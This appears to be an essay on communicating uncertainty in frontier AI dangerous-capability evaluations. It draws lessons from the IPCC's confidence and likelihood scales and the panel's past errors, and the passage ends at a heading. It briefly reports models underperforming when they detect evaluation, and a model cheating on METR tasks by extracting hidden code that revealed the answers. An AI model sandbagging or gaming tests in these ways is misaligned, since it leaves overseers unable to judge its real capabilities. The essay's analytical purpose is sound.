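# Communicating uncertainty in dangerous capability evaluations and frontier AI safety assessments

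## What a dangerous capability assessment reports and where its uncertainty comes from

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time) run these tests before release and often during development. They publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue how much catastrophic risk their models pose. The results influence whether a company releases a model and with which safeguards. They are also subject to several kinds of uncertainty, and much of the difficulty in reporting them comes from failing to distinguish those kinds.

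Most developers test for the same few hazards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that company safety frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. "Severe" has no standard meaning, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on catastrophic risk, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy at least several hundred billion dollars. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, severe harm includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

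### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models, and they know the most about them. Government institutes also test some models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, partly with test sets funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, also test frontier models.

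According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. In 2026 several developers began giving evaluators more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models. In October Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four outside groups. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that a developer can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. So evaluators examine the evidence and publish their conclusions, and everyone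 else has to rely on how well those conclusions are worded.

External evaluators vary in how independent they are of the developer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

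### Kinds of test

Question sets, usually called benchmarks, work much like an exam, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The model answers fixed questions, and evaluators mark the answers against set criteria. In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a goal, such as finding a flaw in software, and evaluators check whether it achieves the goal. In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to get dangerous help out of the model. A human uplift trial measures how much better people with the model do at a task than people without it.

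A question set is cheap and can run overnight, but its results may be only loosely connected to real harm. Uplift trials are closer to the real-world harm that people worry about, but cost far more. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice from the developers' industry body, suggests working roughly from cheap tests to expensive ones. A developer first compares the new model with an older one already judged safe. If that doesn't settle the matter, it tests for particular skills whose absence would stop an attacker. If the model has those skills, the developer simulates a large part of the attack from start to finish, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts.

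The choice of test can change the answer. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, sets two biology results next to each other. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a 153-person trial at the laboratory bench, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage task. These results don't contradict each other, because writing a protocol is a different thing from carrying one out. But a report that mentioned only one of them would leave a very different impression from a report that mentioned only the other. (Nor does "no significant effect" mean no effect. The Forum cautions that a larger trial might find capabilities which statistical noise hid in a smaller one.)

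### From score to release

Before releasing a model, a developer judges its capabilities from test scores and then judges the risk it poses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the clearest published account of this process.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model in scope, and staff decide in advance what score on each test counts as a warning sign. Staff compile the scores, with anything that should affect their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The group can also ask for more evidence first, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, how well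 the safeguards block each one, and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

People exercise judgement throughout this process, and the scores are less conclusive than one might expect. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. In both frameworks, the company also treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users keep finding better techniques after release. A low score therefore shows only the minimum the model can do. The group has to use the rest of the evidence to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

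OpenAI's public reports on GPT-6 Astra in 2026 show how an assessment can change as evidence accumulates. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest threshold for cyber capability. This reflected the limits of a few days' evidence. By September 1 the company had more. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect score on a public benchmark of attack-writing. Because Astra might have seen the benchmark material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor. In expert-led tests, Astra also used previously unknown flaws to break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI now judged that the model met the Critical threshold.

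In the same announcement, OpenAI also assessed the risk, saying it believed the new safeguards had reduced the danger of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) marked the launch two days later.

So OpenAI judged Astra's capability to be Critical and the remaining risk to be acceptable. These judgments are consistent, but the distinction between capability and risk is easily lost in reporting. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined the model to be a "critical" cybersecurity risk. This applied a rating of what the model can do to how much danger it poses, and the Safeguards Report is meant to examine the step from one to the other.

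### Twenty failures

Suppose a developer tests a model on a proxy task, a harmless exercise that experts think requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The model fails all 20 attempts. What can the developer report from this result?

The team measured only that one version of the model, with particular prompts, tools and a time limit, failed all 20 attempts. Even this result carries sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from trying only some of the possible tasks and runs. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail 20 attempts in a row about 12% of the time.

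It is also uncertain how well the exercise represents the real ability, and repeating the exercise won't resolve that. The experts may have picked the wrong skill to test. The Frontier Model Forum describes a model that fails tests of devising new biological threats but could still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. The model may also have the skill but not have shown it. It may have refused to answer, or the testers may have done too little elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or computing time. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed when under evaluation. Attackers can also do things the testers didn't try, such as waiting for better tools or combining two models with complementary strengths.

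The likelihood of harm depends on facts that the exercise doesn't measure. Somebody has to want to cause harm and have the money, materials and expertise that the model can't supply. CSIS compares these requirements to rungs on a ladder, some already in place and some that AI can add. A model that adds two rungs may bring a well-equipped laboratory to the top but leave a novice far below it. Harm might still be improbable even if the model in the example had succeeded in all 20 attempts.

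An estimate of risk doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Suppose two developers both put the chance of serious harm at the same low figure. One has only the 20 failures, while the other has an uplift trial, weeks of red-teaming by specialists, and an outside group that repeated the main tests. A reader has much better reason to rely on the second developer's estimate.

A reader who sees "testing found low biological risk" can't tell which of these questions the developer has answered. In the example, the developer can answer only the measurement question from the 20 failures.

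### Three meanings of "confidence"

Safety reports use the word "confidence" in at least three ways. It can refer to a confidence interval, which is a statistical range around a measured result. It can refer to a confidence level, which is a rating of how well the evidence supports a finding, though statisticians also use "confidence level" for the 95% in a 95% interval. Or it can just mean that the writer feels sure.

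METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol includes all three in one paragraph and separates them unusually well. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counted the cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, well beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable.

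The interval from 5 to 40 hours is a proper statistical statement, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the counting rule is wrong. A reader who took it as METR's overall view would be badly misled. METR prevented this by adding that it considered none of the numbers a robust measurement, which is in effect a rating of the evidence. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It told readers that it based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

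Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend release if it finds that it is "confident" in the safeguards. That word describes the group's state of mind. An outsider can't tell from it whether the group relied on strong or weak tests, or what chance of failure it would accept. The group may have excellent reasons for its confidence, and OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

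### Readers and the two costly errors

Executives read these findings to decide whether to release a model, and regulators read them to check whether a company has met its legal duties. Journalists have to fit them into a headline, which is all most of the public will see. Precise wording matters more for readers further from the tests, because they rely on only a few words.

Those readers can make two kinds of mistake. The first is false reassurance, which means concluding that a model is safe when it isn't, usually by reading "we found no dangerous capability" as "there is none". Bengio and colleagues warn against this inference in red-teaming, because testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws. The second is false alarm, which means concluding that a model is dangerous when it isn't, and this can also do harm. When OpenAI tightened its safeguards for Astra, it warned that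 the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. On OpenAI's evidence, Astra was not a false alarm, but if it had been, the safeguards would have disrupted that work for no benefit.

Developers tend to err on the side of caution. The Frontier Model Forum defends doing more assessment rather than less, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running additional tests. That seems right for additional tests, which are the least burdensome form of over-caution. The comparison is harder when caution means withholding a useful model or, for governments, making rules before the evidence is available. Bengio and colleagues call the problem governments face the "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

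One common response is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the evidence cannot show that it has not. Several companies did this in 2025, when they could not rule out that new models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but "cannot rule out" doesn't tell the public how probable the capability is. OpenAI has taken this precaution even without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold, while in Astra's case the same phrase came with strong test results and was replaced by "meets the threshold" within four weeks.

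The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Like AI assessments, its reports have to present findings of uneven quality to non-specialists. They use one fixed set of terms for how well the evidence supports a finding and another for how probable an outcome is, so their language is a possible model for AI assessments.

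## How the climate panel's confidence and likelihood scales work

Teams of scientists write the IPCC's reports, mostly by assessing what other people's published research supports. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II covers the effects of climate change and how people adapt to them, and Working Group III covers ways of limiting emissions. The same set of reports can therefore include a physicist's estimate of future warming and a social scientist's finding about how farmers respond to drought, and readers need some way to tell how far to trust each one.

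*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all three working groups a common method for describing uncertainty. Its confidence scale rates the strength of the evidence using words only. Its likelihood scale covers the probability of an outcome, and each term on it stands for a range of percentages. Most findings carry one rating, though some carry both.

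### Rating evidence and agreement

Authors first assess the type of evidence (such as theory, observations, model results or expert judgement) and its amount, quality and consistency. They then rate it overall as limited, medium or robust. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work support the same finding.

Chapter teams then rate agreement as low, medium or high. This means agreement across the scientific community, not within the team. Agreement also differs from consistency, since five weak studies might all point the same way while specialists remain divided about what explains the result.

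The two ratings form a grid of nine cells. In the original, each cell contains only the pair of terms, and the shading darkens towards the top right, where confidence is highest. The version below adds the note's instructions on what authors should report in each case.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two terms | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two terms | Confidence or likelihood |
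| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two terms |
| **Low agreement** | The two terms only | No explicit rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible, otherwise the two terms |

"The two terms" here means a phrase such as "limited evidence, low agreement", which authors attach to the finding instead of a confidence level. Three of the nine cells have no explicit rule. This is odd because one of them is medium evidence with medium agreement, which is probably common.

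If authors can go beyond rating evidence and agreement, they combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should generally rise with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, and authors may assign different levels to the same combination of ratings. Under the note, they should reserve "low" and "very low" for areas of major concern and explain why they are presenting such findings.

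Mastrandrea and colleagues stress that a confidence level is not a probability and is different from statistical confidence. In the earlier example, the developer with the uplift trial could claim higher confidence without changing its estimate of harm.

### Adding a likelihood

The likelihood scale has seven standard terms. The Fourth Assessment Report (2007) also used three others in limited circumstances, and the note lets later authors use them when appropriate.

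| Term | Probability of the outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Standard |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Supplementary |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Standard |
| Likely | 66–100% | Standard |
| More likely than not | More than 50%, up to 100% | Supplementary |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Standard |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Standard |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Standard |
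| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | Supplementary |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Standard |

Most of these ranges overlap. "Likely" covers any probability above about 66%, so an outcome with a 97% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely" and "extremely likely". The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so the difference between 65% and 67% matters little.

"About as likely as not" is the term most open to misuse. The note forbids using it to express a lack of knowledge. A probability near one half is a substantive claim, and a team that can't support it should report its evidence and agreement ratings instead.

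Authors may base a likelihood on statistics, on model results or on a structured survey of expert opinion. The note sorts findings about a quantity into six cases, according to how much the authors know.

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| A. The quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement terms, with no confidence level |
| B. Its direction, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two terms |
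| C. Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two terms |
| D. A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E. The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| F. A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

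In cases E and F, authors can leave out the confidence level only if it is high or very high. Readers should therefore take "very likely" with no stated confidence level to mean that the authors have high or very high confidence in that probability.

When authors have enough information, the note recommends a number or a full probability distribution over any of the likelihood terms. It also encourages them to report outcomes with a low probability and large consequences, because risk depends on both. If one finding depends on another, they should rate the two separately. For example, scientists might know very well what a metre of sea-level rise would do to a city without knowing whether the sea will rise that far.

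### The traceable account

Because a rating is a judgement, the note requires a written record of how the authors reached it, called a traceable account. The account belongs in the main text of the chapter and describes the authors' evaluation of the evidence and agreement behind a finding. It can also cover the standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled different lines of evidence, and what they had to assume.

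*Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) examines one such account from the Fifth Assessment Report. The IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases "likely" caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010. It had two studies, each with a 5–95% range, and took the smallest range that covered both, to one decimal place. A 90% interval would normally be called "very likely", but the IPCC lowered this to "likely" to allow for sources of error that the studies had not fully captured. For example, both studies had to estimate how far their climate models might be wrong, and they did so in different ways.

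Other scientists need the authors' account of how they chose the rating, as well as the word "likely", to see exactly where calculation stopped and judgement took over, and to argue that the authors lowered the rating too much or too little.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also give advice on how to reach a judgement. They suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view, become overconfident in it, and anchor on earlier estimates. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding a system.

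### One finding, part by part

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the amount by which the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The Fifth Assessment Report's finding about it, which Dethier quotes, uses both scales three times:

- "Likely in the range 1.5°C to 4.5°C with high confidence" asserts that the true value has at least a 66% probability of lying in this range, and that the evidence for this probability is strong. Up to about a third of the probability may lie outside the range.
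- "Extremely unlikely less than 1°C (high confidence)" uses one of the supplementary terms. It puts the probability of such a low value at 5% or less, again on strong evidence.
- "Very unlikely greater than 6°C (medium confidence)" puts the probability of a very high value at 10% or less, but on weaker evidence.

The note's rules made "high confidence" optional in this finding but required "medium confidence". The "medium confidence" label is arguably the finding's most important qualification, because the worst outcomes lie above 6°C. A summary that kept the likelihood terms but cut the bracketed confidence terms would make the upper limit look as well supported as the lower one.

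The finding doesn't identify any value in the range as the most probable, including the midpoint, 3°C. It isn't a forecast, because actual warming also depends on emissions, which would need a separate finding.

### How the scales changed

The IPCC has qualified its findings with set terms since its first report in 1990. It introduced common guidance for all its Working Groups with the Third Assessment Report (2001), for which Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote a long guidance paper. Chapter teams adapted the advice to their own material, and the Working Groups ended up using the terms differently.

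The guidance for the Fourth Report was shorter and more systematic. It defined confidence as the chance that a statement was correct. "Very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10 and "very low" less than 1 in 10. The separate likelihood scale had its own percentages.

Confidence was meant to describe whether an analysis or statement was correct, and likelihood whether an outcome would occur. But the statement "rainfall in this region will decrease" is correct exactly when rainfall decreases. "High confidence" in it meant about an 80% chance that it was correct, and calling the decrease "likely" meant a chance of more than 66%, so authors often had two numerical scales for the same thing. They also used the scales inconsistently. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, which the co-chairs of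 the Working Groups wrote to explain the 2010 changes, Working Group I mainly used likelihood, Working Group II used a mixture, and Working Group III rated only evidence and agreement.

The 2010 note kept the five confidence terms but removed their numbers, after a review by the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, advised against using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to vaguely defined outcomes. The note also required authors to base every key finding, including those expressed as a likelihood, on a rating of evidence and agreement. Under the earlier guidance, authors had rated only the amount of evidence. Now they also had to consider its type, quality and consistency.

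The Sixth Assessment Report kept the same approach, as Dethier notes. It gives a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C. It assigns only medium confidence to the upper end of the "very likely" range.

The Seventh Report is still in preparation, and the 2010 note was still the reference in early 2026. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a steering committee prepared for two workshops that February, cites the note as the source of the panel's confidence statements. The IPCC has not endorsed the document. The committee describes GRADE, a system from health research, as a complement to the note. GRADE rates the certainty of a body of evidence on risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias, which are considerably more specific criteria than "quality".

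In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) recommend an updated framework for evidence about how well past climate policies have worked. They argue that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement but should come from a repeatable process, and they want IPCC authors to base the ratings on systematic reviews. Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note, is a co-author. Any change would have to come soon to affect the whole assessment cycle, since the IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of Working Group I's first draft for August to October.

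### How confidence and likelihood relate

Removing the odds from the confidence scale left a harder problem. What does it mean to have medium confidence in a probability?

The climate sensitivity finding shows the difficulty. The panel has medium confidence that a value above 6°C is very unlikely, but high confidence that the value is likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. If at least two-thirds of the probability lies in that range, at most a third can lie above 6°C. A value above 6°C must then be "unlikely", and this conclusion seems to inherit high confidence. It is therefore unclear whether the panel has medium or high confidence about values above 6°C.

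In 2018, Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed that confidence applies to a probability claim, not to the outcome itself. The panel's authors can consistently have strong evidence that an outcome's probability is below a third and weaker evidence that it is below a tenth. With the same evidence, they can give a wider probability range with more confidence or a narrower one with less.

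Their formal model sorts a collection of probability distributions for the quantity into tiers by plausibility. The most plausible tier might represent medium confidence. Adding the next tier gives a larger set, which represents high confidence. At either level, an outcome is rated with a range, from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. The high-confidence set contains every distribution in the medium-confidence set, so its range can never be narrower.

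In one illustration, the top tier contains two probability distributions for climate sensitivity. The probability of a sensitivity above 6°C is almost zero in one and just under 10% in the other, so the reported finding is "very unlikely (medium confidence)". The next tier adds three more distributions. If the probability were 30% in one of these, the finding would be "unlikely (high confidence)".

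Helgeson, Bradley and Hill also argue that likelihood is not enough on its own. The Fifth Report's range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C matched the one the IPCC gave in 1990, 1995 and 2001. Scientists had learned a great deal in between, which only a rating of the evidence could show.

A philosophical reply, *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, argues that the IPCC could not apply this model coherently. If the model's probabilities are objective chances, like the chance that a particular atom decays within an hour, then confidence is the IPCC authors' degree of belief that the true chance lies in a given set. That interpretation is coherent, but it doesn't fit climate science, where the spread in published estimates of climate sensitivity, for example, mostly reflects what scientists don't know rather than chance.

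The probabilities might instead be the authors' own degrees of belief, given all the evidence. This interpretation suits the subject better, but the model then needs many distributions, each based on all the evidence. Few such distributions exist even for climate sensitivity, which scientists have studied in this way for longer than most quantities, and there is no accepted method for ranking them. Helgeson and his colleagues also wanted confidence to express the weight of evidence, but a larger set of distributions can't rest on more evidence than a smaller one if every distribution already reflects all of it.

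The reply's author also rejects having the IPCC use distributions from published studies, which the author suspects is what Helgeson and his colleagues had in mind. Most of those studies use only part of the evidence, such as ancient climates or recent temperature records, so their distributions don't represent anyone's overall view. Scientists need to combine the studies rather than rank them. The Sixth Report noted that if two independent lines of evidence each make an outcome improbable, the outcome is even less probable when scientists consider them together. A rule that reports the highest probability in a set of studies can't produce that lower probability.

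The reply is a persuasive objection to using the model as a procedure. Few author teams have a set of complete distributions to sort, and an AI developer with a handful of test results is even less likely to have one. But the basic point about precision holds without the model. Any evidence that a probability is below a tenth is also evidence that it is below a third, so the looser claim always has at least as much support. This resolves the apparent contradiction about values above 6°C.

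Dethier examines what "likely" means in practice in the IPCC's reports, where the word covers two different kinds of claim. The greenhouse gas finding above came from classical statistics, where a 90% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated uses. The climate sensitivity finding came from Bayesian statistics, where a 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and some prior assumptions.

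The IPCC sometimes merges Bayesian and classical results into a single likelihood statement. Dethier compares three studies that the Sixth Report used to estimate the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019. A Bayesian study gave a 5–95% range of 0.89°C to 1.17°C, a classical study gave 0.92°C to 1.30°C, and another gave 0.94°C to 1.22°C. The IPCC took the smallest range that covered all three, to a tenth of a degree, and called the result, 0.8°C to 1.3°C, "likely". Because the range combines Bayesian and classical results, "likely" can't refer here to a degree of belief or to a long-run frequency.

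Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is a "thin" score. It expresses how compatible a claim is with the evidence, according to the best method the authors had. This makes the practice consistent and lets the IPCC summarise a field whose members use many different methods. But readers can't safely treat the score as a probability in a decision calculation, for example by multiplying it by the cost of a disaster. Dethier attributes this limitation mostly to imperfect studies, which would remain even if the IPCC settled on one kind of statistics.

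He also suggests a useful rule for choosing between the scales. If authors know that a neglected source of error would weaken a result, they should lower the likelihood, as they did for greenhouse gases. If they can't tell which way the error would shift the result, they should keep the likelihood and express the doubt through the confidence level. IPCC authors don't reliably follow this rule, and Dethier wants the panel to clarify when to use each option.

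### How IPCC authors read the terms

The people who write the reports also disagree about what the terms mean. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, cite earlier interviews in which some IPCC authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate. To measure the differences, they ran an online survey in 2018 of experts who were contributing to the Sixth Assessment Report and its special reports. The survey link drew 346 people, many of whom skipped questions.

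Experts in the physical sciences knew the note best. Among them, 81% said they followed its guidance on confidence "always" or "very frequently", compared with 69% of earth scientists and about half of life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the exact gap is unreliable. But some written comments also suggest that the guidance suits some fields poorly. One social scientist complained of "being shoehorned into current confidence language guidelines" when findings depended on human choices and values.

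Kause and colleagues then showed the experts seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement and asked for a confidence level for each. More than 200 people answered each question. Their ratings rose with both evidence and agreement, as the note prescribes, but the experts gave slightly more weight to evidence. When evidence and agreement were both low, only 12% declined to assign a confidence level, although this is the only combination for which the note tells authors to report the evidence and agreement terms without one.

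The last task combined the two scales. Each expert saw "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired once with high confidence and once with medium confidence, and gave the lower and upper ends of the probability range that best represented each phrase. They did this for the phrases alone and again for full sentences from IPCC reports. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if the whole range fell within the official one.

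| Phrase | Official range | Answers within it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

Even with high confidence attached, no more than half of the answers matched the official definition. With medium confidence, the experts gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%. Under the note, "likely" means 66–100% whatever the confidence level, so these experts were still reading the confidence scale as a statement about probability, even after the odds had been removed from it.

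Kause and colleagues see a contrast with the model of Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, in which higher confidence goes with wider ranges. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the model is a rule for writers choosing how wide a claim to make, whereas the survey tested how people read a claim that somebody else had worded. A reader who followed the model would also leave the range for "likely" unchanged.

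Some of the inaccuracy may reflect inexperience. Kause and colleagues think a substantial number of the respondents had never worked on an IPCC report, and they recommend training. One respondent avoided the problem by reporting evidence and agreement separately and never using the other terms, because the two ratings could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

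## How governments, journalists and critics received the climate scales

The best-known failure of the IPCC's probability language is a sentence that misused its scales. In its Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2007) wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The claim was false, and the IPCC didn't correct it for nearly three years.

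### The Himalayan glacier error

Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, traced the claim to its sources. In a 1996 paper, the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov suggested that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. An Indian environmental magazine, *Down to Earth*, repeated the figures in 1999 as if they applied to the Himalayas, and changed the date to 2035. The IPCC seems to have copied the magazine's text. It also copied the magazine's table, including a division error that made one glacier's retreat look almost six times as fast as it was. It cited a report by the campaign group WWF that didn't contain the area figures.

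The result was contradictory, with the glaciers disappearing by 2035 in one sentence and "likely" shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres, about three times their actual area, in the next.

Reviewers caught some of this before publication. After the scandal, the United Nations and the IPCC commissioned an outside review, the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), which examined the log of comments on the draft. One reviewer had pointed out the contradiction and another had cited research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, but neither comment led to a correction.

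In two comments, Japan's government questioned the probability of the melting. According to Banerjee and Collins, the authors answered that they had made appropriate revisions, one of which was to insert "likely" before "shrink". That term stands for a probability of at least 66%, but it entered the report as an editing change, apparently without new evidence. The authors kept "likelihood ... is very high", which isn't a term on either scale because it joins the name of one to a level from the other.

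In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) expressed regret that the authors had applied its procedures poorly. It maintained that there was robust support for its broader conclusion that the loss of mountain ice would accelerate and reduce water supplies. That was a reasonable defence of the science, but it didn't help anyone who had relied on the date.

An AI evaluator who uses a fixed scale should treat a change from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" as a change to the finding, and recheck the evidence before making it. The evaluator should also remove phrases that resemble the scale's terms but aren't on it, such as "low likelihood" or "highly probable", because readers will interpret them in their own way.

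### High confidence in vague statements

The InterAcademy Council's committee found a wider problem in Working Group II's Summary for Policymakers, the short document that governments approve and that most officials read instead of the full report. Under the guidance then in force, authors were generally supposed to use the confidence scale only for findings with much evidence and high agreement. The summary nevertheless gave "high confidence" to statements that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020 and that adapting to sea-level rise could cost at least 5–10% of GDP. Each statement rested on a small number of unpublished studies.

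Other statements were too vague to be proved wrong. The summary expressed very high confidence that "some future impacts" of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. It had high confidence that central and eastern Europe would see drier summers, more dangerous heatwaves and more peat fires, but gave no date or amount of warming. The InterAcademy Council conceded that such a statement might well have an 80% chance of being true under some circumstances, but for that reason readers learned almost nothing from the rating. Even "up to 50%" is too vague, since a fall of 1% would satisfy it.

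The confidence scale does not prevent authors from making a claim so vague that it is uninformative. AI developers could easily do the same. A company could have very high confidence that its model "may offer some assistance with some biological tasks", a statement that is also true of a textbook.

The committee wanted all three Working Groups to rate evidence and agreement in their summaries, and to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes supported by enough evidence. It also doubted that a separate confidence scale added anything to a likelihood. For example, it argued that instead of stating very high confidence that a pair of fair dice is extremely unlikely to show two sixes, one could just say that two sixes are extremely unlikely.

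This seems to me the weakest part of an otherwise strong review.

 

The dice example works only because everyone knows how fair dice behave. If the dice were a stranger's and untested, a reader would want to know how good the evidence was, and most AI evaluations are closer to that case.

In *Decisions taken by the Panel at its 32nd Session* (2010), the IPCC welcomed the review, but its new guidance kept a separate confidence scale.

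### A sea-level range with a part missing

The Fourth Report's sea-level projection had a different fault. It was carefully calculated but incomplete. The report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s across its emissions scenarios. This range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, in which the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica speed up and discharge more ice into the sea. Scientists had begun to observe such changes but couldn't yet model them well enough to agree on a figure.

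The IPCC did disclose the exclusion, but *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, dismisses the disclosure as a "wispy, flagging gesture" towards a serious conflict. Many readers still took the range to be complete, an easy mistake because its top looked like an upper limit. The top was also lower than the 88 centimetres in the 2001 report, so the outlook seemed to have improved, although much of the difference came from how the two reports had treated uncertainty.

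The mistake can affect how engineers design levees. *Uncertainty* points out that levees designed for the middle of the projected range are very different from those designed for the high end. An engineer who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have planned only for the processes that the models included.

Of the climate episodes, this one is closest to an AI evaluator's position. Suppose a developer measures how much a model helps novices plan a biological experiment, but has no test of whether it helps them fix mistakes at the bench. The developer can put a valid 95% interval around the planning result. The interval won't account for the bench work, however many more novices take part, but a reader who sees only the interval will assume that it does.

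A caveat elsewhere in the document is not enough. The sentence that gives the number should also state what the number leaves out and, if the evaluator knows, whether including it would probably raise or lower the number. The IPCC knew that faster ice flow would raise the sea further, even though it couldn't say by how much. AI evaluators often know the direction too, since better elicitation usually reveals more capability.

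### Which terms the author teams chose

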